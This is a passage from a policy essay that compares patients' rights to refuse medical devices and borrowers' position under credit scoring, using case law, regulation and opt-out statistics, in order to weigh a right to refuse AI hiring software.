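That right applies even to treatment that plainly works. In the Ontario case *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave a blood transfusion to an unconscious woman after a car crash, although she carried a card refusing blood on religious grounds. The transfusion may well have saved her life, but the court still upheld a $20,000 award against him. American law also lets competent adults refuse treatment, with no general exception for approved devices. Approval permits a company to sell a device and a doctor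 to offer it.

In practice, the right to consent mostly covers the procedure rather than the device. A patient agrees to have a blocked artery widened, and the surgeon picks the catheter. The patient relies on official testing of the catheter, much as passengers rely on the testing of lift cables, but she can avoid the catheter by refusing the procedure.

### Approval and clearance in the United States

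The riskiest new devices, such as replacement heart valves, are supposed to go through *premarket approval*, one of the two main routes to the US market that the Supreme Court described in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The manufacturer submits every study it knows of and a full account of the design and manufacturing process. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. The agency weighs benefits against risks, so it once allowed a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. After approval, the manufacturer needs permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness.

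Most devices that need FDA review take a shorter route called *clearance*, or 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Congress created this route in 1976, when it let existing devices stay on the market and wanted new ones to be able to compete with them. This standard is weak because a new device can be equivalent to a bad one. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court used figures from a 1987 congressional hearing to contrast the time the FDA spent on this kind of review with the time it spent on the longer one.

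| | Premarket approval | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer shows | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Similarity to a device already on sale |
| Average review time | 1,200 hours | 20 hours |
| Devices in 2005 | 32 | 3,148 |
| Can an injured patient sue over the design under state law? | Generally no | Generally yes |
| Can a patient refuse the device? | Yes | Yes |

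The FDA was open about the limits of clearance. When it cleared a Medtronic pacemaker lead in 1982, it told the company that its clearance letter did not "in any way denote official FDA approval" and that suggesting otherwise would be misleading.

### Lohr, Riegel and the right to sue

Lora Lohr had that lead in her chest when her pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. She sued Medtronic in Florida for negligence. The company argued that the 1976 act barred her claim because it stops states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court let her design claim proceed. The FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form, so there was no federal design requirement for Florida's negligence rules to conflict with.

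Charles Riegel's case had the opposite outcome. A Medtronic balloon catheter ruptured during a procedure in 1996, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. His doctor had used it in a heavily calcified artery, against the instructions, and had inflated it beyond the stated limit. Without deciding whether the catheter was defective, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that Riegel couldn't sue over its design or label even if it was.

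The catheter had gone through full approval, so federal law required Medtronic to make this particular device almost exactly as the FDA had approved it. The Court reasoned that a state's duty of care is also a requirement, because a company that breaches it has to pay damages. If New York law required a different catheter, it therefore imposed a requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal one.

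Justice Scalia, who wrote the main opinion, added the practical argument that juries don't see the patients a device helps. Suppose a catheter saves 50 patients and injures one. The FDA considers all 51, but a jury meets only the injured patient, so it may punish the company for a design that does far more good than harm.

Justice Ginsburg dissented. Congress had acted after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women, and she found no sign that it meant to protect manufacturers from lawsuits. She thought Congress wanted to control state approval schemes, especially California's. Patients had kept suing drug companies through decades of equally strict federal review. The act offered no federal compensation, so a patient injured by an approved device could be left with nothing. She would have let a manufacturer use the approval as evidence of its care, and argue that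 a claim was barred if it actually conflicted with what the FDA had approved.

Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) seems to give the better account of what Congress wanted. Justice Stevens, who voted with the majority because of the act's wording, agreed with her about the history and said that weighing injured patients against future ones was the Court's own policy argument. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label doesn't generally prevent patients from suing over inadequate warnings. A patient's right to sue may therefore depend on whether a drug or a medical device injured her.

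Even under *Riegel*, a patient can sue if the manufacturer broke FDA rules, for instance by using a weaker material than the approved design specified. Manufacturers would like wider protection. DRI (2017), an association of lawyers who defend companies, argues that clearance has changed so much since 1982 that courts should reconsider whether it blocks lawsuits too.

A device company thus gets protection from some lawsuits only after one of the most demanding reviews that any product faces, and patients can still refuse the product. A Californian employer can reject an applicant's opt-out on the grounds that its software works, without showing anyone evidence. A patient left with a damaged heart and no compensation can lose much more than an applicant who is unfairly rejected, but the device company must provide far more evidence before the law blocks the patient's claim.

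### Eight visits to an implant factory

In Europe, private firms certify the riskier devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the firm. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to assess its quality system for making breast implants. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel in the approved design.

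Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But they did have to be alert, and if a certifier had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court also said that certifiers are there to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim compensation from them.

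France's highest civil court applied this test in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). In 2004, PIP made about 20,000 implants but bought none of the approved gel. Because TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department, the court considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. It still overturned part of the ruling against TÜV Rheinland, because the lower court had held the certifier responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began.

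TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP deceived it with a sophisticated fraud, and French criminal courts did treat TÜV Rheinland as a victim. It also says that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. Both points may be fair, but the second is little comfort to a patient with one of those implants in her body. A hiring vendor could deceive an auditor in a similar way by submitting a carefully tested model for audit and selling employers a cheaper one.

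After the scandal, the EU required unannounced audits at least once every five years. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting them to cases where the certifier has a particular reason, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025). Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation blamed the current rules for unnecessary costs and for delays before patients get new devices.

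In *Medizinprodukte*, the German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband objects to the change. Its members sell audits, so it has an interest in keeping them, but the PIP case supports its argument. An auditor who visits only when something looks wrong has to spot the warning signs first, and TÜV Rheinland's auditors didn't notice a year in which PIP bought no approved gel.

### The Epic sepsis model outside its developer's tests

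Hospitals also use software that no regulator has reviewed. Epic sold its sepsis model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, as part of its medical records system and without FDA clearance. A 2021 study at the University of Michigan's hospital measured an AUC of 0.63 for the model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. About 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis, so roughly one alarm in eight was for a patient who had it.

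Michigan wasn't simply an unlucky place to test the software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Part of the spread may come from differences in how researchers test. If they use each patient's highest score from the whole stay, the software can get credit for a warning that came after doctors had started treatment.

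Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Unlike the first, it is trained on each hospital's own data, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four American health systems and 227,091 hospital stays. These results are much better than the first version's, so it would be unfair to judge the current product by the old one.

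Most of the software's alarms can still be false because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the software catches 40 of them but also flags a fifth (190) of the other 950. Only 40 of its 230 alarms are right. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

### Recalls and missing trials

The FDA does review many other AI products, nearly all of them by clearance, which doesn't require the manufacturer to test the product on new patients first. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 of these devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for cleared devices in general. The most common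 cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, but a later study makes the evidence for testing less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. After allowing for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, with heavily overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Whether the product included hardware mattered more, with recalls affecting 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

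A low recall rate is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Someone has to notice a fault before a manufacturer can recall the product, and if a program misses a small tumour, the hospital may never connect the later cancer with the software.

Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 to registered trials, and only three to studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. They probably missed some trials, because they relied on links in the FDA's summaries, which might not include trials that began after clearance. They also point out that the FDA does some monitoring that the public can't see.

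More than half of the devices in Ren and colleagues' sample had some kind of clinical study. This is compatible with the count of three, because most studies measure whether software reads a scan correctly. A program might find 20 extra tumours in 10,000 scans and still help nobody, if those tumours would never have caused symptoms. A cleared device may therefore be accurate without anyone knowing whether it makes patients better off.

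### Research without consent

Medicine does sometimes proceed without consent, even when the treatment is experimental. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug helps people whose hearts have stopped. The patients are unconscious, and their relatives rarely arrive in time. Since 1996, an FDA rule has allowed such trials if an ethics board, with the agreement of a doctor who isn't involved, finds that they meet several conditions:

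- The patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- The patients can't consent, nobody can consent for them in time, and researchers can't identify them in advance.
- The patients themselves may benefit.
- Researchers couldn't practicably carry out the trial if they had to get consent.

In exchange, the researchers must also consult the communities where the trial will take place, announce it there beforehand and publish the results. An independent committee must monitor the data. The researchers must try to reach a relative in time to ask for consent or hear an objection, and tell the patient or her family about the trial as soon as they can. The patient can then leave the trial without penalty.

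Some trials have also let people refuse in advance. When researchers tested the blood substitute PolyHeme on badly injured Americans in the 2000s, people could opt out by wearing a bracelet. About 13% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the others. Although chance could explain the difference, wearing the bracelet was not a foolish choice.

A second rule lets an ethics board waive consent for research with minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or a routine check-up. A hospital might use it to compare two ways of reminding patients about appointments. The board can grant the waiver if the study couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise, needs any identifiable records it uses, and won't harm the participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform people afterwards. The FDA has applied much the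 same rule to the trials it regulates since January 2024. Under the general federal rules, if a patient has refused a hospital's request for broad permission to use her records in future research, the board can't waive her consent to that use.

Same-day hiring comes closest to meeting these conditions. In a longer search, the employer can ask the applicant for consent by email. Emergency researchers may skip consent because the patient can't answer, not because the treatment has passed a test. If they already had proof that it worked, they would hardly need the trial.

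### Telling patients about AI

A patient who knows that software is being used in her care can do more than refuse it. Suppose a program listens to her appointment and writes the doctor's notes, but enters a dose of 50 milligrams instead of 15. She can ask to check the notes if she knows about the program, but otherwise she will probably assume that the doctor wrote down what she said. She may also object to being recorded, even if the notes are accurate.

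But hospitals use software everywhere. Machines that record the heart's rhythm have suggested diagnoses for decades, and few people think a doctor should ask permission each time. A patient who signs 12 notices before a scan is unlikely to read the one that matters. She might also refuse a program that would have caught her cancer. The doctor is responsible for the diagnosis whether or not the patient was asked about the software.

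The law professor Glenn Cohen concluded in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that existing American consent law mostly doesn't require doctors to mention AI. Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a sensible middle course in the medical journal JAMA in 2025. Disclosure would depend on how much physical harm an error could cause and whether the patient could act on the information. By that test, a doctor should probably mention a program that records the appointment but needn't mention one that sharpens scanner images.

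Some states have since gone further than the older consent law. Since 1 January 2026, health-care providers in Texas have had to tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment, though in an emergency they can do so afterwards. California requires a notice on messages written by generative AI about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read them first. Neither rule gives patients a right to care without AI. Illinois comes closer for recorded or transcribed therapy sessions. Since August 2025, therapists there have needed the client's consent before using AI to help with them.

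The EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when software helps to make decisions about them in certain listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Most diagnostic software falls under the act as a medical device rather than as a listed use, so this duty doesn't cover it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would change how the act deals with medical devices, and TÜV-Verband warns that exempting them could create new risks for patients.

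A duty to tell patients about the use of AI is easier to defend than a general right to refuse it. Telling a patient takes one sentence, while a hospital that has to offer an AI-free version of every service may need extra radiologists on every shift. Ploug and Holm's case for refusal is strongest where hospitals still have the radiologists to offer a human reading.

### Declining a device and declining to be judged

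A patient who refuses a catheter can choose drugs, another procedure or no treatment. These may be bad options, but her refusal is complete because nobody puts the catheter in her artery. An applicant who refuses hiring software still wants the job, and the employer still has to choose between her and other people. She can ask for someone or something else to judge her application, but it has to be judged somehow.

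The patient's right protects her body, so a surgeon can respect it by doing nothing, whereas an employer that does nothing with an application has rejected it. This difference weakens the comparison between patients and job applicants, and it means medical law can't establish that an applicant is entitled to a human recruiter.

But it doesn't help the employer much either. Regulators can approve a device that suits most patients partly because each patient and her doctor can still decide against it. Job applicants have no such second check on hiring software under California's exception. If the software misreads an applicant's speech because she stammers, she can't refuse it as she could refuse a catheter. Approval designed for products that people can refuse would be too weak to replace her say.

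## Credit scoring, which people mostly cannot refuse

For more than 50 years, American borrowers have been in much the same position as those job applicants. Someone who wants a mortgage can't tell the bank to ignore her credit score, and nobody asked her permission to keep the file behind it. Lenders rely on evidence that scores predict who will repay, rather than on her consent. Credit scoring is the longest-running case of validation without an opt-out, but borrowers got some rights in return that Californian job applicants don't have.

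### How lenders build and use a score

To build a score, a developer might take the records of 100,000 people who borrowed money several years ago and note which ones fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next two years. It then looks for facts in their earlier records that distinguish those people from the rest, and assigns points to each fact. A borrower might get 60 points for having no late payments, 15 for using most of her credit limit and 10 because her oldest account is only three years old, for a total of 85. If 6% of past borrowers with that total fell behind, the lender treats her risk as 6%.

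Lenders set a minimum score or charge more as the risk rises. The best-known American scores, from the company FICO, run from 300 to 850. Payment history and debts make up about two-thirds of the calculation. Many landlords and insurers also look at credit records.

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) notes that even the best-rated loans sometimes default and the worst-rated are sometimes repaid. It adds that loan officers who use their own judgement ordinarily look at the same credit records. A borrower who avoided being scored would therefore still be judged on those records.

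Lenders can check their predictions much better than employers can. They learn within a few years who repaid, and a rejected applicant's credit file may later show how she handled a loan from another lender.

The Federal Reserve found that credit scores predicted risk well for the population as a whole and for every major demographic group except recent immigrants. Their short credit histories looked like those of young people, who repay less reliably, so their scores were lower than their repayment justified.

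### What American borrowers get in place of an exit

In the 1970s, Europe began applying rules on fair handling of personal data to businesses in general, while the United States seriously applied them to private companies only in credit reporting (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *The European Union general data protection regulation*, 2019). The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets credit bureaus collect a person's records from lenders without that person's consent. The three large bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion.

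When hackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax in 2017, the victims couldn't move their files to a more careful company. A person can freeze her file so that new lenders can't see it, but most of them will then turn her down. The law gives her one real opt-out, from the lists that credit bureaus compile for unsolicited credit offers, but it doesn't let her opt out of being assessed.

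Her other rights begin when a lender refuses her. The lender normally has 30 days to tell her, and she is entitled to the specific reasons. It can't just say that her score was too low, but it can say that her balances are too close to her credit limits. It must also disclose the score it used and name the bureau that supplied it, and she then has 60 days to ask that bureau for a free copy of her file. If she disputes an entry, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it can't verify. She can sue a bureau that breaks these rules.

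She can also argue that an accurate file gives the wrong impression. A lender that considers credit history must, if she asks, consider evidence that the history doesn't reflect her creditworthiness. This duty is in *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of Regulation B, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A woman who missed three payments while in hospital could send in her medical records. The lender has to look at them, but it can still refuse the application.

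### The proof that lets a lender count someone's age

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Lenders may use only one of these, age, in a scoring system, and only if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". This is an early example of a law that lets an organisation do something otherwise forbidden if it has statistical proof.

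The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* sets four conditions for that proof:

- The system must rest on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable recent period.
- Its purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness in light of the lender's legitimate business interests, such as limiting bad debts.
- The developer must have built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
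- The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it as necessary so that it keeps predicting well.

A lender can buy a credit scoring system from someone else but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the system fails that validation, it no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it works well elsewhere. California's 2024 draft was much more lenient because it would have let an employer rely on the vendor's own evaluation.

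The regulation doesn't specify how often lenders must revalidate their scoring systems. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* suggests comparing late payments across score bands, or checking whether new applicants still resemble the people in the original test. If the late-payment rate among borrowers with 85 points rises from 6% to 11%, the lender has to adjust the system.

Congress and the regulators accepted statistical proof as grounds for using only one characteristic, age, and kept the other bans. Even for age, the law limits what good proof can justify. Suppose a lender's data justify 5 points for borrowers under 25, 25 points for those aged 40 to 61, and 20 points for those aged 62 or over. The lender must give the oldest group at least 25 points, because the law doesn't let it treat them worse than any younger group. It can't use race or sex at all, even if they would improve its predictions.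 It also can't use statistics about how likely a group of people is to have children and lose income, and it must judge the reliability of part-time income from the applicant's own circumstances.

The permission is even narrower in practice. According to *When You Use Credit Scores*, from BankersOnline, a compliance website for bankers, systems that ignore age don't have to meet the definition, and the bureaus' scores ignore it. BankersOnline adds that a lender may legally use an automated system that fails the test. Regulation B then classes the system as "judgmental", and the lender can consider age only in a limited way, such as asking whether someone will retire before she has repaid a loan. A lender can therefore reject a borrower by computer without the proof, though it needs the proof to count her age.

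### Who checks the proof

Regulation B does not require an outside body to certify a credit score. The lender is responsible for validating it, and bank supervisors may examine the lender's work. Mortgages get some extra scrutiny. Federal rules that include eCFR's *§ 1254.2 Definitions* require Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American home loans, to validate the credit score models they use.

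Supervision became lighter in April 2026. Three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models, and one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit scores (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sensibly advises banks to compare a model's predictions with what happened, have independent experts challenge the model, and monitor products they buy even if the vendor keeps the code secret. But supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents.

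It also defines the risk of a bad model as the risk of adverse *financial* consequences, such as losses and errors in a bank's accounts. A model that wrongly refuses 500 reliable borrowers costs the bank some interest, which the bank might consider a small problem, but each of those borrowers loses the chance to buy a house or a car.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in the same month. It kept the validation standard for age but removed the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law unintentionally if its practice harmed a protected group more than others and it couldn't justify the practice. The CFPB now holds that the act doesn't recognise this kind of claim. Lenders still may not intentionally use a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race or sex.

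The change probably makes validation less valuable to lenders. Suppose a score rejects 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. Under the effects test, the lender had good reason to keep evidence that the score predicted default, because it might need it to defend itself. It now has less reason to do so under this act, though a separate law on housing discrimination still matters for mortgages.

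The new version has applied since 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits are challenging it. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that fair-housing groups and two analytics firms sued in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the Supreme Court may well eventually agree with the CFPB, because the act lacks the wording that usually supports claims about effects. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announces a second case, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed on 29 October. Rouzer, writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, argues that the protections are still necessary because lenders continue to refuse mortgages to applicants of color more often, even when credit scores and incomes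 are similar.

### A sound model with the wrong facts

A validated score can still be wrong about a borrower because her file is wrong, and validation may not reveal this. Suppose 500 people's files show an unpaid debt, but 50 of those debts belong to someone else with a similar name. Of the 450 people who really have the debt, 135 (30%) default on their next loan. Of the other 50, two (4%) default. The developer sees 137 defaults and assigns all 500 people a risk of about 27%. The score will pass a calibration test because that figure matches the group's default rate, even though it is almost seven times too high for the 50 people whose files are wrong.

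The Federal Trade Commission published a study in 2012 of how common errors are in credit reports. It recruited 1,001 people and had an expert go through their reports from all three bureaus with them. Participants who found an error that might matter disputed it, and FICO calculated a new score from the corrected file.

About 26% of them found such an error, and 21% got a bureau to change something. The score changed for 13%, and for 5% it rose enough to move them into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. Only one person in 250 gained more than 100 points. Most files were therefore good enough for their purpose, but 5% of 200 million files would be ten million people.

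The commission later contacted 121 participants whose disputes the bureaus had not fully accepted. Of these, 84 still thought the bureau was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Some of them may have been mistaken, but an expert had just helped them, and most borrowers don't get that help.

Nobody has repeated that study at the same scale and with the same design, so newer evidence is weaker. When Consumer Reports and the advocacy group WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their credit reports in 2024, 44% found an error and 27% found a serious one. People who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and no expert confirmed the errors they found.

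Evidence about disputes is more worrying. The CFPB reported that in 2021 the three bureaus gave relief on fewer than 2% of the complaints it studied, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus blamed credit-repair companies that send complaints in bulk, which is surely part of the explanation. But in January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million for failing to investigate disputes properly, among other things. It found that Equifax had ignored evidence people sent and let deleted errors return to their files.

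The same order covered a coding error that gave lenders wrong scores for about three weeks in 2022. According to Equifax, the scores of just under 300,000 people moved by 25 points or more. The scoring formula had not changed, but a server fed it wrong values. A borrower who checked her file might have found nothing to dispute, because the mistake happened between the file and the score.

Suing can help, within limits. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car in his own name because TransUnion's report flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. A jury found for him and 8,184 others, but in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that 6,332 of them couldn't claim damages for the alerts, because TransUnion hadn't sent their reports to any business.

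### People with no usable file

Correction rights do little for people with little or no credit history. The CFPB estimated in 2015 that 26 million American adults had no file at a national bureau in 2010. In 2025 it revised its method, roughly halved that figure, and estimated that about 7 million had no file in 2020. Around 25 million more had files too thin or too old for a conventional score that year.

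These people have in effect left the system, and few of them benefit from being outside it. A recent immigrant who has paid her rent on time for three years may have no score because her landlord doesn't report to a bureau. A lender that doesn't use other evidence will turn her down or charge her more, much as it would charge the borrowers who opted out in the earlier example.

Scores also work less well for people with little credit history. The economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson estimated in 2021 that scores were about 5% less accurate at predicting default for minority borrowers, and about 10% less accurate for the poorest fifth than for the richest. They attributed most of the gap to sparse data rather than to biased formulas. Borrowers can't fix this by disputing errors, since every entry in a sparse file may be correct.

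### SCHUFA and the question of who decided

Europe approached the problem through its general law on automated decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, is a private company with data on more than 68 million people (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). After a lender refused a man a loan because of his poor SCHUFA score, he asked SCHUFA to explain how it had worked out the score and to delete some of his data (Thomas Helbing, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*). SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and said that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

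In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's top court held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, could have said that it decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have explained a formula it had never seen.

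The ruling brings decisive scores under Article 22, so a bureau needs one of the exceptions to that article. Borrowers did not gain an unconditional right to refuse, because one exception lets national law authorise scoring. The ruling's reach also depends on what counts as relying "strongly" on a score. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers regarded the score as important but usually not decisive. Outsiders can hardly check this, just as they can't tell whether a Californian recruiter has really analysed a score.

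The court went further on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the bureau had used and how, in a form she could understand. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but the bureau might tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If the bureau claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

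That is better than the American list of reasons in one respect, because it can tell a borrower how far she was from passing. But American lenders must send a notice to anyone they refuse, while the Austrian customer had to ask and then go to court.

### Germany's scientifically recognised method

Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act also set a validation rule. It permitted the use of a score only if the bureau had calculated it with a scientifically recognised mathematical and statistical method, from data that demonstrably mattered to the prediction. The bureau could not rely on addresses alone. Unlike Regulation B's standard, the rule covered credit scores whether or not they used age.

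But even a recognised method, such as logistic regression, a well-respected standard technique for estimating probabilities, can give poor results when someone applies it to bad data. The rule also did not make scores easy to understand. According to Blasek (2025), people could learn that SCHUFA used logistic regression, but not which facts counted in their own case or how much.

The German court that referred the SCHUFA case doubted that Section 31 was compatible with EU law. In 2024 the government sent the Bundestag a bill to replace it with a new Section 37a, but the bill lapsed with the early election of 2025. A later draft, from early 2026, would have banned the use of addresses and bank account data in scores altogether. Bitkom (2026), which represents technology companies, objected that this would endanger established ways of preventing fraud and harm consumers. The proposals still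 required a recognised method, but they also excluded some data however well it predicts, as does the American ban on using race and sex.

Germany has also been late to adopt an EU directive on consumer credit. Countries had until 20 November 2025 to write it into national law, but a parliamentary committee was still reporting on the German bill in April 2026 (Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026)). The directive lets a borrower whose lender assesses her automatically ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision, but it doesn't let her refuse the assessment in advance.

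SCHUFA changed its score before the legislature settled the matter. In March 2026 it introduced a version that people can calculate themselves and that uses 12 criteria, down from about 250 in its older scores. The court cases probably contributed to the change. Borrowers still can't refuse the new score, but they can see that opening another credit card will lower it.

### Did people accept this bargain?

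Credit scoring has lasted for decades without a right to refuse, and defenders of testing can reasonably ask what harm that did. Lenders have strong evidence that scores predict repayment. Borrowers learn why they were denied credit and can correct mistakes in their files. In the 2012 study, about four in five people who disputed an entry got some change. Most people outside the system would be better off in it. On this reading, the right to correct a file made it tolerable that people could not refuse scoring.

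The other reading is that people tolerated credit scoring because they had no choice. Someone who needs a mortgage will accept a score whether or not she thinks it is fair, so her acceptance doesn't show that she approves. No large campaign has demanded a right to refuse scoring, but such a right would help borrowers little if lenders assumed the worst about anyone who used it. People have repeatedly demanded more control when they could. For example, Congress made credit freezes free in 2018, after the Equifax breach.

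The second reading explains people's behaviour better. The arrangement is also hard to call a bargain, because the bureaus' paying customers are mostly lenders, who can tolerate errors that are rare on average. But the first reading is correct that the rights are worth having and help most borrowers more than an opt-out would. A borrower with someone else's debt in her file needs the debt removed, because a loan officer who read the same file would also turn her down.

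These rights work because a credit file consists largely of facts that someone can check. If a file wrongly lists a missed payment in March, the borrower can disprove it with a bank statement. Interview software might score a job applicant's tone of voice three out of ten. If California gave her every right that American borrowers have, she could get a copy of the score and the reasons for it, but she would have no comparable record to dispute it with.

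## What a right to refuse achieves in practice

An applicant who can't dispute her interview score might prefer to avoid the interview software altogether, and an opt-out would in principle let her do that. But if applicants can't find the opt-out, or if it sends them to a worse judge, it protects them no better than an audit that every system passes.

### Patients who think they have opted out

The best figures come from England, where patients can stop the National Health Service (NHS) from using their confidential records for most research and planning. These patients aren't refusing an automated decision, and their own care doesn't change, so they lose little by opting out.

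*NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% at the end of May 2021 to 4.97% a month later. The government had just announced a plan to gather family doctors' records into one database, and campaigners were urging people to keep out of it. Women opted out more than men, and people in their thirties more than any other age group. Rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, with no clear link to how poor an area was.

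The rate has hardly changed since. It was 5.36% in late 2025, according to *GPDOO numbers* (2026), a note by medConfidential, which campaigns for patients' control over their records. The group also cites polls in which about 20% of people believe they have opted out. The polls worded the question differently, but if they are roughly right, about three in four people who think they have opted out are mistaken.

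The procedure may be partly to blame. Until 2018, a whole family could use one paper form for both opt-outs, one for records leaving the family doctor and one for wider uses. Now a family needs a paper form for the first. For the second opt-out, everyone over 13 has to apply online, and younger children need a different form sent by post.

In Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 64% of people who said they had opted out were confident that the NHS keeps data safe, compared with 52% of people in general, so those who say they have opted out aren't especially hostile to the NHS. Of those who were comfortable with the use of their own data, 41% said they had opted out. That is far above the official rate of 5%, so the survey must include many people who are wrong about their own status. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the other 95% agreed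 to anything.

### Saying no to an airport camera

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses face scans to check the identity of American air passengers. The scans are officially voluntary. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), written for the Algorithmic Justice League, which wants the TSA to stop the scans, draws on reports from 420 travellers at 91 airports. Of these travellers, 237 had asked to opt out. Officers let 195 of them do so and scanned or turned down 29, while the other 13 weren't sure what had happened.

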